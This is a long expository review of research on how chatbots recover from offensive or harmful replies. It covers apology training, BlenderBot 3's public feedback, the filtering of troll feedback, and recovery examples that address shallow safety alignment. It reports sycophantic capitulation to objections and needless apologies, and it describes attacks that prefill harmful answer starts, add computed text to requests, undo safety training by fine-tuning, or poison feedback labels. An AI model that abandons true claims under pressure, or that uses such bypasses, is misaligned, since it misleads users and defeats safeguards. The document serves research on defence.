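Annotators sorted at least 200 of each model's replies to objections into attacks, replies that ignored the objection, apologies and other replies. The "apology" category also included replies that accepted the criticism without saying sorry. Apologies rose from 19.2 percent of replies for plain BlenderBot to about 90 percent after fine-tuning.

Raters also saw pairs of replies to the same objection and chose the one more likely to lead to a civil conversation. In the revised paper, they preferred the fine-tuned BlenderBot to the plain one by 83 to 17. The first version of the paper reports a similar margin and compares more systems. The last column in the table below shows how often raters preferred the fine-tuned BlenderBot to the system in each row.

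| Source of the reply | Safe replies | Perplexity | Word-overlap F1 | Raters preferring fine-tuned BlenderBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BlenderBot | 99.9% | 8.1 | 0.247 | – |
| Plain BlenderBot | 95.2% | 10.9 | 0.164 | 79% |
| BlenderBot with a safety layer | 99.3% | 10.9 | 0.103 | 81% |
| Reddit-trained model of the same size | 84.3% | 14.1 | 0.145 | 90% |
| Crowdworkers | – | – | – | 51% |

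The safety scores are a poor guide to how well a model recovers when a user objects. Plain BlenderBot scored 95.2 percent even though it accepted fewer than one objection in five. The safety layer scored almost as well as fine-tuning, but it responded to the complaint about the kitchen remark by suggesting a chat about backstroke, whereas raters strongly preferred an apology.

Fine-tuning also improved DialoGPT. Its perplexity on recovery responses fell from 55.8 to 7.6, and raters preferred the fine-tuned version by 88 to 12, both on civility and on which reply they would want in a long conversation. Unmodified DialoGPT was a weak chatbot, so the long-conversation result may partly reflect that fine-tuning made it better at conversation in general.

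Raters preferred the messages of a BlenderBot trained on the unfiltered replies to those of the crowdworkers it had learned from, by 61 to 39. The researchers suspected that this was because some of the human replies were poor and the model's were longer, since they had set it a minimum length of 20 tokens. When they counted only the 300 cases in which the human reply had passed validation, the margin shrank to 55 to 45. In the 101 cases where the human reply was at least 20 tokens long, raters preferred the human by 58 to 42. Neither of these last two margins is statistically significant, but together they suggest that length and poor human replies explain much of the model's apparent advantage. The comparison with plain BlenderBot avoids the length problem, because both versions had the same minimum.

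Filtering the training data made little visible difference. In civility comparisons with plain BlenderBot, the version trained on unfiltered replies won 81 to 19, and the version trained on validated replies won 79 to 21. Filtering dropped 30 percent of the collected replies and may have removed some bad apologies, but the model learned to apologise even without it.

A much larger model did not learn the behaviour without such training. *OPT* (2022) describes a language model with 175 billion parameters and reports its results on SaFeRDialogues. The model is about 65 times larger than the Reddit-trained model in the table, but its perplexity of 14.7 and F1 of 0.141 were close to that model's scores. The paper concludes that future dialogue experiments with the model should include fine-tuning on curated datasets.

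All of these tests evaluate only a single reply. Raters predicted which reply would lead to a more civil conversation, but nobody continued the conversation to check these predictions. Ung and colleagues left that for future work.

### What happened to ordinary conversation

On Blended Skill Talk without personas, perplexity rose only from 11.6 to 11.8. The model also gave varied replies to 788 ordinary messages from the test set. Seven replies appeared more than once, and together they made up 1.9 percent of the total. Three of the seven were needless apologies, including "I'm sorry, I didn't mean to make you feel uncomfortable." The model therefore still overcorrected, but much less often than the version that had learned from personas.

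Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that perplexity measures the probability of a reference reply and doesn't take into account the replies a model generates. Developers can therefore change how a model selects its words, and greatly change how people rate it, while perplexity stays almost the same.

The researchers therefore also compared whole conversations between people and each chatbot. Judges read two conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to at length. Over 125 comparisons they split 55 to 45, and the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the larger share is

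$$0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.55\times0.45}{125}} \approx 0.55 \pm 0.087$$

or about 46 to 64 percent. The interval includes an even split, which is why the result is not significant. It also includes a real preference for either chatbot, so fine-tuning may have made the model somewhat less engaging, or somewhat more, without the test detecting it.

A test of this size would usually miss a moderate difference. If judges overall preferred one chatbot by 55 to 45, a study with 125 independent comparisons would have only about a 20% chance of finding a significant result. This chance is called the test's power, and raising it to 80% would take nearly 800 comparisons. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that most human evaluations in language research use too few items or raters. The median evaluation rates 100 texts, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022),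 so the SaFeRDialogues test was roughly normal in size for the field.

Even the interval of 46 to 64 percent is too narrow, because the formula assumes 125 independent comparisons. The comparisons used only 45 conversations with the fine-tuned model, so an unusually dull or lively conversation could influence several judgements. In the extreme case, where all judgements of the same conversation agreed, there would be only 45 independent results and the interval would widen to about 40 to 70 percent.

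Plain BlenderBot also had a persona to play and, in a third of the conversations, a set topic, while the fine-tuned model had neither. A persona gives a chatbot something to talk about but may also make its conversation stilted. Either effect could hide a change caused by the training.

To show that the fine-tuned model was little less engaging, the researchers would have needed to decide in advance how large a loss they could accept and then rule out anything larger. For example, they might have accepted 45 percent of judges preferring the fine-tuned model. If the two chatbots were equally engaging, the researchers would need nearly 400 independent comparisons to get a confidence interval that went no lower than 45 percent. The method of comparison also matters. Smith and colleagues found that asking people to choose between two replies at every turn tends to work well for models trained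 on different datasets, while comparing whole conversations is better for subtle differences that emerge over several turns. A needless apology is visible in a single turn, so the turn-by-turn method might have revealed it sooner.

### Stock apologies and misplaced ones

In the test conversations containing objections, the five most common replies made up 85 percent of the fine-tuned BlenderBot's output (82 percent elsewhere in the paper). The most common began "I'm sorry, I see it now- thanks for letting me know" and promised to reflect. The second differed from it only by a space, and the fifth by only one word. For the fine-tuned DialoGPT, the top five made up 60 percent. Plain BlenderBot's replies were bad but more varied, with the top five making up 4 percent.

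The crowdworkers' apologies were less uniform than the chatbot's. Their most common three-word phrase, "I am sorry", occurred in 9 percent of replies. The chatbot probably repeated itself more because it used beam search, which builds several possible replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. A general apology is fairly probable after almost any objection, so beam search can choose it every time, while a specific apology suits only a few contexts.

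Most of the objections named the offence, so a reply that would fit any of them ignores information the user has just given. If someone explains why a joke about disabled people was cruel, "I see it now" gives them no evidence that the model understood. A user who objected three times in one conversation would quickly notice the model repeating itself, but the raters had little chance to because each judgement covered a single pair of replies.

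The model also apologised for remarks that were not aimed at it. In one conversation about the fact that women could not vote until 1920, the user called this sexist, and the model apologised and promised to reflect. In a pair of test conversations, someone reported that a hairdresser said she couldn't fix their ugly hair, and the reply criticised the hairdresser. The model agreed and continued normally when the reply explicitly identified her as the speaker ("That's an awful thing that she said to you!"), but it apologised for causing offence when the reply left this implicit ("That's an awful thing to say to another person!").

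Ung and colleagues describe these as failures to use common sense and to work out what words refer to. They suggest collecting more conversations close to the boundary, as Xu and colleagues did when they had people search for a chatbot's weak points. Pairs like the two about the hairdresser would be useful training data, because their wording is nearly identical and a model that responds only to critical words cannot get both right. Ung and colleagues give these cases as examples and do not estimate how often such mistakes occur.

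Needless apology seems to have become less common since then, at least in refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) finds that successive OpenAI and Anthropic models apologise less when they refuse a request. OpenAI's models moved from apologising towards judging the request and redirecting the user. A model that refuses without apology may still apologise whenever a user complains.

### An apology without a change in behaviour

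When the fine-tuned model promises to reflect, its parameters do not change, so it can make the same remark again in a new conversation. Ung and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The apology stays in the text the model reads for the rest of the conversation, so it might affect later messages there, but they did not measure this. Meta later tried to train a chatbot on users' complaints with BlenderBot 3.

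*Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that an apology repairs a relationship only if both sides recognise each other as moral agents and the person apologising can choose to behave differently. On this view, chatbots cannot apologise. A reader who thinks chatbots have some form of intention could reject that conclusion and still accept the narrower complaint that a promise to reflect misleads the user when no reflection will follow. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems, finds that researchers claim more for such systems than the systems have demonstrated. The crowdworkers' replies contained many promises that a person could keep, and the model copied them without being able to keep them. Target responses for a model that cannot learn from the conversation would be better without such promises.

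Empty apologies may also fail to calm people down. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, mostly from a website where people compare chatbots. The user's next message was hostile after 3.16 percent of the assistant's apologies, compared with 1.66 percent of its other messages. In a small sample of 53 actual apologies, a model acting as judge found that 30 only deflected the problem.

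These figures do not show that apologies make users angry, because an assistant apologises more often when a conversation is already going badly. After the researchers controlled for hostility in the user's earlier message, the odds of hostility were 1.25 times as high after an apology as after other messages, down from 1.56 without that control. Models that apologise more also meet less hostility overall. Most of the apologies were probably for errors or refusals, and few for insults. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a reply that sounds civil to a rater will reliably produce a civil conversation. Zeng and colleagues advise developers to respond to such deflections by improving the answer instead of apologising again.

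### Whether a model should accept every objection

When a user complains that a chatbot's remark was offensive, accepting the complaint is usually sensible. The user knows better than the model whether the remark hurt, and a needless apology does less harm than an argument about whether it was an insult. Accepting complaints also fits the researchers' plan to encourage feedback. However, users sometimes object to things that are true. If a model explains that a vaccine is safe, the user calls this offensive and dangerous, and the model gives the stock reply "I see it now", it abandons a correct claim. Training of this kind can therefore make a model sycophantic.

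An experiment with factual questions shows how one-sided training can go wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two language models debate trivia questions, with each producing several alternative replies at every turn. The alternatives formed a tree of possible conversations. Each reply $y$ received the score

$$s(y) = \text{correct}(y) + \sum_{y' \in c(y)} s(y')$$

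where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that directly follow it. A reply therefore earns credit for right answers later in the conversation as well as its own. The researchers paired high-scoring replies with low-scoring alternatives and used the pairs for supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation. Some pairs rewarded giving way to a correct objection and others rewarded resisting a wrong one.

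They compared models trained on only one type of pair with a model trained on an equal mixture. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. The second column shows how often an opponent talked the model into a false belief, and the last two show its accuracy on trivia before and after the user expressed doubt and asked, "Are you sure?"

| Training | False beliefs adopted | Accuracy before doubt | Accuracy after doubt |
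|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 73.1% | 40.1% |
| Accepting objections only | 85.8% | 65.2% | 55.7% |
| Resisting objections only | 15.1% | 43.9% | 43.5% |
| Equal mixture | 22.7% | 73.2% | 73.4% |

Training a model only to accept objections made it much easier to misinform. A model trained only to resist them kept its answers even when they were wrong. Its starting accuracy also varied enormously between training runs, so the average of 43.9 percent is unreliable. Training on a mixture of both raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9 to 63.9 percent on a test with equal numbers of right and wrong objections.

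SaFeRDialogues resembles the accept-only condition, although the comparison is imperfect. A program can check answers to trivia questions, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their model decided whether to give way by comparing how plausible the two answers were. There is no similar answer key for whether a joke was cruel, so developers would have to rely on people to judge which objections are mistaken. The low agreement in SaFeRDialogues suggests that those people would often disagree.

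Current models do not accept every objection, but an apology does not reliably mean that a model has changed its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,310 scenarios in which a user challenges a model's answer and collected replies from 14 models, ranging from small open ones to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A third of the replies contained an apology, and in 59 percent of those the model kept its original claim. Apologies rose from 22.5 to 42.4 percent when the same criticism was worded more strongly, so the models were responding partly to the user's tone.

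The models were often right to keep their claims, since about 96 percent of their initial answers to factual questions were correct. Apologising while keeping a claim may still confuse users, who could take "I apologise" to mean the model has corrected an error. Models also reacted very differently to the accusation that their advice could cause harm, which is the challenge closest to the objections in SaFeRDialogues. GPT-5.2 kept its advice 24.5 percentage points less often than its own average after such an accusation, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept its advice 19.9 points more often than its own average. Alnasser and colleagues did not judge whether the advice was harmful, so neither reaction is clearly better.

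They do offer a useful distinction for writing recovery responses, because they label the social side of a reply separately from what happens to its claim. A model can express regret for hurting someone without withdrawing a true statement, or correct a mistake without apologising at length. In SaFeRDialogues, apology and retraction nearly always occur together, because the workers were told to accept the criticism and most of the original messages deserved it. Training a model to separate them would require examples of mistaken objections and of objections aimed at other people, each with a reply that takes the user's feelings seriously and explains the disagreement.

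## BlenderBot 3: learning from users' complaints after release

Paid workers wrote the objections in SaFeRDialogues. When Meta released BlenderBot 3 in August 2022, it wanted objections from people who had chosen to talk to the chatbot. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) planned to record conversations and complaints, retrain the model on them in large batches, release the new version and repeat the process. They argued that crowdsourcing can't supply enough conversations and may miss what users want to talk about.

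### The self-feeding chatbot

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier, similar system, a "self-feeding" chatbot that collected training examples from its own conversations. After each user message, a classifier estimated the user's satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, the conversation continued and the user's message became an example of what to say in that context. Otherwise the chatbot wrote, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" The system saved the answer, cleared the conversation history and invited the user to pick a new topic, rather than trying to repair the conversation.

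The classifier worked because it used the user's reaction. With only 1,000 rated examples, it reached an F1 of 0.84 at detecting dissatisfaction. Hancock and colleagues also tried asking for feedback whenever the chatbot's confidence in its reply was low, but the best F1 was 0.56, with a precision of 0.39, because confidence was often high when the reply was wrong. Searching for typical complaints from a list had a precision of 0.91 but caught only 27 percent of the cases of dissatisfaction.

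In a sample of 200 answers to the chatbot's question, 53 percent were messages it could have sent unchanged, such as "my favorite food is pizza". The others were suggestions, instructions or lists of options. Hancock and colleagues used all the answers without cleaning them. They trained the chatbot to predict the feedback as a second task, using a special token to distinguish it from ordinary replies.

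The researchers tested how often the chatbot could pick a person's actual reply from 20 candidates. Adding the extra data to 20,000 examples of human conversation raised accuracy from 30.3 to 39.7 percent. Adding it to 131,000 examples raised accuracy only from 44.7 to 46.3 percent. On average, 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as 60,000 messages from satisfied users, probably because each answer addressed a mistake the chatbot had made. Training on the chatbot's own replies lowered accuracy with the smaller dataset to 19.3 percent, or to 22.7 percent when the researchers kept only replies that seemed to satisfy the user.

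The users were still crowdworkers, and the chatbot could only choose among 127,712 stored messages. The test measured ordinary conversation, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot learned to respond better to complaints.

### FITS: which kind of complaint is most useful?

Writing a better answer takes more effort than clicking thumbs-down, and many users won't do it. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected several kinds of feedback on the same replies to find out how much the extra effort is worth. Their dataset, FITS (Feedback on Interactive Talk & Search), contains over 14,000 conversations in which crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with a task, such as choosing gravel for a driveway. Most of the chatbots could search the internet.

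After every reply, the worker rated it as satisfactory or not. For a bad reply, the worker described the problem in free text and chose whether the chatbot needed a better search query, better use of the search results, or some other improvement. Then the worker supplied what was missing, which could be a query, a relevant passage or a better reply.

If the worker wrote a better reply, the conversation continued as if the chatbot had sent it. Without these corrections, a weak chatbot might have got stuck, and the worker would have had to give up. With them, reviewers judged that 90.4 percent of the conversations completed the task. Breakdowns were common, since workers accepted only about half of the replies in the first round of training data (19,868 of 38,523). Most were failures to help, unlike the insults in SaFeRDialogues.

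The researchers used the feedback to train two models, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about three billion parameters. BlenderBot 2 searches the internet and writes a reply from the results. SeeKeR first writes out the relevant knowledge as a separate step, which makes it easier to correct.

Written feedback can serve directly as a training target, but ratings require another method. The simplest is reranking, in which a separate model learns to predict the ratings and picks the best of several drafts. Reward-based learning trains the chatbot on those best drafts. A third method, DIRECTOR, gives the chatbot a second output that scores each possible next token. The chatbot combines this score with the token's ordinary probability as it writes, so it can learn from bad replies what to avoid.

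The table shows the percentage of replies that crowdworkers rated as good in new conversations.

| Feedback and training method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments as targets | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Better replies as targets | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the search steps | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, with reward-based learning | 36.4% | – |
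| Ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Ratings and step corrections, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Knowing which step failed was more useful than having a better final reply. SeeKeR improved more with DIRECTOR trained on good-or-bad ratings than with supervised fine-tuning on human-written replies, but the reverse was true for BlenderBot 2.

Workers also rated each conversation out of five, and these scores improved less consistently. BlenderBot 2 started at 3.09. Better replies raised its score to 3.37, but reranking lowered it to 3.00 and reward-based learning to 2.83, even though both methods had increased the share of good replies. Apparently, a chatbot can give a larger share of good replies and still be less helpful over a whole conversation.

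Xu and colleagues then collected feedback on the improved models and retrained SeeKeR with the best method. Word-overlap F1 on unfamiliar topics rose from 20.9 to 21.5 percent, a small gain reported without human ratings. The researchers also warned that detailed questions might drive away members of the public, who aren't paid to answer them.

### What went into BlenderBot 3

The largest version of BlenderBot 3 started from the 175-billion-parameter OPT. Shuster and colleagues fine-tuned it on about four million examples, mostly of answering questions, using search results and making conversation. About 62,000 came from FITS and 6,000 from SaFeRDialogues. The researchers also mixed in about 600,000 examples from the model's original training data.

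The largest model saw each example once, so SaFeRDialogues made up about 0.15 percent of its fine-tuning examples, whereas half of Ung and colleagues' mixture was breakdowns. Even so, its perplexity on the SaFeRDialogues validation set was 6.2, compared with 10.8 for plain OPT, though the other conversational data may explain part of this improvement. Shuster and colleagues did not ask people to judge how the model answered objections, so it is unclear how well it still apologized when so little of its training data showed it how.

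Crowdworkers rated 64.8 percent of the model's replies as good on the FITS tasks, compared with 43.0 percent for OPT with a few examples in its prompt. The feedback had come from conversations with much smaller chatbots, so old complaints may remain useful when a developer moves to a larger model. But BlenderBot 3 also had plenty of other training, so FITS can't explain the whole difference. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), presents DIRECTOR as part of the system, but according to the technical report, the released version used the step corrections from FITS and did not yet use DIRECTOR.

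Shuster and colleagues kept the 2020 design, in which a separate safety layer changes the subject. This had proved safer than training the model to change the subject itself. They trained the layer's classifier partly on Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, and a keyword list caught additional messages. Users who mentioned self-harm or certain medical topics received prepared replies.

In a test with hateful messages and no safety layer, a classifier flagged 42.6 percent of the large model's replies as offensive, compared with 6.5 percent for the original BlenderBot.

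Users could click a thumbs-down under any message and choose a reason, such as "Rude / Inappropriate". The chatbot then apologised with a prepared message and sometimes asked what it could have done better. The training on SaFeRDialogues could therefore only matter when users typed their objections. Even then, an objection that quoted the offensive words might have triggered the filter, making the chatbot change the subject.

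### The public release

On 5 August 2022, Meta opened the chatbot to adults in the United States who agreed not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reported that the chatbot claimed Donald Trump was still president and voiced antisemitic stereotypes. ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who advised people not to take such systems seriously. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive replies painful to see but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building robust systems. Fortune (2022) noted that Meta had warned at launch that the chatbot might make rude comments, and had given this as its reason for collecting feedback.

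On 8 August, Pineau published figures for the first 260,000 chatbot messages. Users had flagged 0.11 percent as inappropriate (fewer than 300 messages), 1.36 percent as nonsensical and 1 percent as off-topic, but only a quarter of the participants had given any feedback.

Users left many inappropriate messages unflagged. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) examined 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months, with about 2.8 million chatbot messages. Users flagged 0.10 percent of these messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers who read a sample judged 1.1 percent inappropriate. If the sample was representative, the chatbot sent roughly 30,000 inappropriate messages, which could have affected up to 13 percent of conversations. The true share is probably lower, because some conversations will have contained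 several.

Many of the flags were also doubtful. Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message, and the majority decided whether it was good.

| User's reaction | Messages that crowdworkers rated as good |
|---|---|
| Liked | 89.7% |
| None | 82.5% |
| Disliked for another reason | 70.5% |
| Flagged as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Flagged as inappropriate | 45.8% |
| Flagged as off-topic | 38.4% |

A flag is still informative, since crowdworkers disapproved of 54 percent of the messages flagged as inappropriate but only 17.5 percent of those with no reaction. These numbers also give a rough upper limit on the share of inappropriate messages that users reported as such:

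$$\frac{0.0010 \times 0.54}{0.011} \approx 0.05$$

Users pressed the button for reporting inappropriate messages on at most one in twenty of the messages that crowdworkers judged inappropriate. A developer who trained a model only on these reports would miss nearly all the failures, and almost half of the messages treated as failures would be ones that other people found acceptable.

An earlier check by Shuster and colleagues looked more encouraging, but it used a much easier test than a majority vote. It counted a dislike as confirmed if any one of three crowdworkers agreed with it, and it confirmed 79 percent of users' dislikes.

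About a quarter of the conversations counted as adversarial, meaning that a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of the messages. Crowdworkers found 2.4 percent of the chatbot's messages inappropriate in these conversations and 0.59 percent in the others, but users flagged about 0.10 percent in both. People trying to get an insult out of a chatbot have little reason to report it when they succeed, so the failures they find are especially unlikely to appear in the complaints.

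### Malicious and careless feedback

Some users also give false feedback on purpose, for instance by approving of insults. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways to filter it out. They took messages that crowdworkers had labelled safe or unsafe and assigned about ten to each simulated user. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly. The others were trolls, who in the main experiment gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a safety classifier, not a chatbot, on 200 of these messages and tested it on correctly labelled ones.

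To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with classifiers trained on the others. They could then remove every label that differed from the prediction, or remove all the data from users whose labels differed too often. The best method in the main experiment combined the two, removing all the data from the least reliable users and only the suspicious labels from everyone else.

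Another method gave each label a score that also depended on the user's record:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability the classifier gave the user's label, $g$ is the average of this probability over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Suppose the classifier is undecided about one label from each of two users, so $f(x)$ is 0.5 for both. If the first user's other labels average 0.9 and the second's average 0.2, then with $\alpha = 0.5$ the scores are 0.7 and 0.35. A threshold of 0.5 keeps the first label and removes the second. This method reduced the error rate in the main experiment from 31 to 15 percent.

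The next table gives error rates for the simpler filters. "Gaslight trolls" submit only subtly worded unsafe messages and label them all as safe.

| Filtering | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Both combined | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

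Filtering did little harm when everyone was honest and helped a great deal against ordinary trolls, but it made matters worse with gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suspected that this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same subtle kind, so the classifiers meant to catch the false labels had no such examples to train on. They considered gaslight trolling realistic.

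They also tried the score on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, where it identified bad user messages more accurately than judging each message separately did. Users had not labeled these messages, so the experiment did not test whether the score can detect false complaints.

All of these filters measure trust by agreement with a classifier. An honest user who takes offence at things most people accept will therefore look much like a troll. Removing all of that user's submissions discards minority views of what is offensive, which Xu and colleagues' 2020 work already risked missing. Before filtering out a user, a developer could have people read some of that user's complaints.

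### Retraining on the public's conversations

Meta carried out the next step of its plan in 2023 with BlenderBot 3x. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on crowdworkers' judgements and users' feedback, then used it to label replies in the public conversations as good or bad. They trained the new chatbot to produce the good replies. For the bad ones, they used Cringe Loss, which lowers the probability of each token in the reply relative to other tokens the model considers likely.

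Evaluators rated 94.4 percent of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3 percent for BlenderBot 3, and BlenderBot 3x also gave safer replies in difficult conversations. BlenderBot 3x was trained partly on crowdworkers' judgements, so this comparison doesn't show how much the users' own complaints contributed. The users' flags may have been most useful for choosing which messages crowdworkers should review.

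BlenderBot 3x did not use the free-text comments. A related project, *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022), tried to turn such comments into training targets with two helper models, one that detects whether a user is satisfied and one that corrects the bad reply. The researchers kept ratings and better replies for only 20 percent of the chatbot messages in the FITS training data, to imitate a real release, where most users give no feedback.

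### Complaints in ordinary chat logs

Users of current assistants also complain without pressing a button, by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for this implicit feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, two large collections of conversations between people and language models. They asked whether a model learns more from the content of a complaint, for example that the user wanted clarification, than from knowing only whether the user was pleased.

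Using the content of the feedback improved performance on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues conclude that such feedback helps researchers understand users but is a noisy learning signal. One possible explanation is that a complaint about a long answer usually concerns one fault, and a new answer that fixes it can still be bad in other ways. Both benchmarks measure the general quality of answers, so a model could have become better at handling complaints without scoring higher.

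*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) makes a more favourable claim about user feedback in its title. If users do notice problems that a language model misses, developers can't simply replace users' complaints with an automatic grader. When a crowdworker finds a message acceptable that a BlenderBot 3 user flagged, the user may have clicked carelessly, but may also have known something the crowdworker didn't, such as what the question was meant to ask. This is especially likely for messages flagged as off-topic.

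Developers can sometimes find out which it was by acting on the complaint and checking whether the conversation improves. In FITS, for example, the chatbot had to continue from the user's correction. Complaints can also supply test cases, even when they are too noisy to train on. Anthropic later used conversations from its feedback buttons this way.

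## Recovery examples: learning to turn back from a harmful start

A conversation can also break down partway through a single response. Suppose a user asks how to break into a house and the model's answer begins, "Step 1: Find out when the owners". A text that begins as a list of instructions usually continues as one, so the model will tend to finish the list, even if it would have refused the request at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) calls this tendency autoregressive consistency. The user wanted the instructions and won't object, so no user turn will signal the breakdown, and the model has to interrupt itself.

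Models choose tokens partly at random, so a harmful start sometimes occurs. Some interfaces also allow prefilling, in which the person sending the request writes the first words of the model's answer. Attackers use prefilling to avoid refusals, and developers use it for testing, as Anthropic later did with real conversations.

### Why refusals are only a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's responses. They call this shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small Meta model from 2023, began 96.1 percent of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

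Their first experiment used base models, which have had no safety training, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6 percent of the requests, but only to 2.1 percent when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Google's Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. Base models have already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so developers can make a model look safe by teaching it a few opening words.

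To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared base models with their safety-trained versions, token by token. They collected a harmful answer $y$ to each request $x$ and measured how differently the two versions predicted the token at position $k$, given the harmful answer up to that point:

$$D_k = \sum_{v} p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

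The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two versions agree. If there were only two possible tokens and safety training had raised the probability of one from 0.10 to 0.95, the divergence would be about 2. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training made little difference to the rest of a harmful answer once it had begun.

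A model like this can still look perfectly safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a whole harmful answer $h$ is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest:

$$p(h\mid x) = p(h_1\mid x)\; p(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

Training can reduce the probability of a whole harmful answer to zero by making its first token impossible, even if the rest of the answer would be certain to follow that token.

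The usual training methods don't push a model to learn more than this. People who write example responses don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful start that a low reward could discourage.

Shallow alignment also helps explain why later fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's safety training. After six updates on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's share of harmful responses rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and its predictions had changed most in the first few tokens. Harmless data can also weaken safety training. Fine-tuning the same model to summarise chat messages raised its share of harmful responses to 23.4 percent, though a Gemma model barely changed. When the researchers added a penalty for changing the first five tokens, Llama's share was only 3.2 percent, and its summaries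 were almost as good. Anyone who fine-tunes an assistant on conversational data should therefore retest its refusals.

### Building a recovery example

Qi and colleagues' main remedy was to train the model on the missing case, turning back from a harmful start. Each recovery example combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an earlier project in which people had tried to provoke a model, and excluded any that appeared in their tests. They generated the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful answers with a copy whose safety training they had undone.

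During training they cut the harmful answer off after $k$ tokens and placed the refusal directly after it. For the request about the house, an example might look like this:

| Part | Text | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| Request $x$ | how to break into a house | no (mask 0) |
| Start of the harmful answer $h_{\le k}$ | "Step 1: Find out when the owners" | no (mask 0) |
| Refusal $r$ | "I cannot fulfill your request." | yes (mask 1) |

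The refusal interrupts a sentence, so the text isn't coherent English. Qi and colleagues point out that neither people nor models are likely to write such text on their own, so developers have to construct it.

The loss has two parts:

$$L(\theta) = 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

The first part trains the model to refuse after the harmful start. Half of the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal with no harmful start. Otherwise $k$ is a random whole number from 1 to 100. The second part is data mixing, which trains the model to keep answering harmless requests as it did before. Here $x'$ is a harmless request from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and $y'$ is the response that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave before this training.

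Each batch contained 16 safety examples and 64 harmless ones, and on average only eight of the 80 included a harmful start. The model trains on each harmless answer to the end, which also keeps it from learning to break off everything it writes. But none of the harmless examples had a bad start, so the model never practised recovering from a needless refusal.

### Results on Llama 2

The table shows the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful response. One of the other attacks adds specially computed text to the request, and another tries many settings for random sampling. Qi and colleagues tested both on two sets of requests.

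| Attack | Before | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful start of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful start of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful start of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful start of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computed text added to the request | 36.5%; 65.6% | 18.4%; 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9%; 84.3% | 11.3%; 1.0% |

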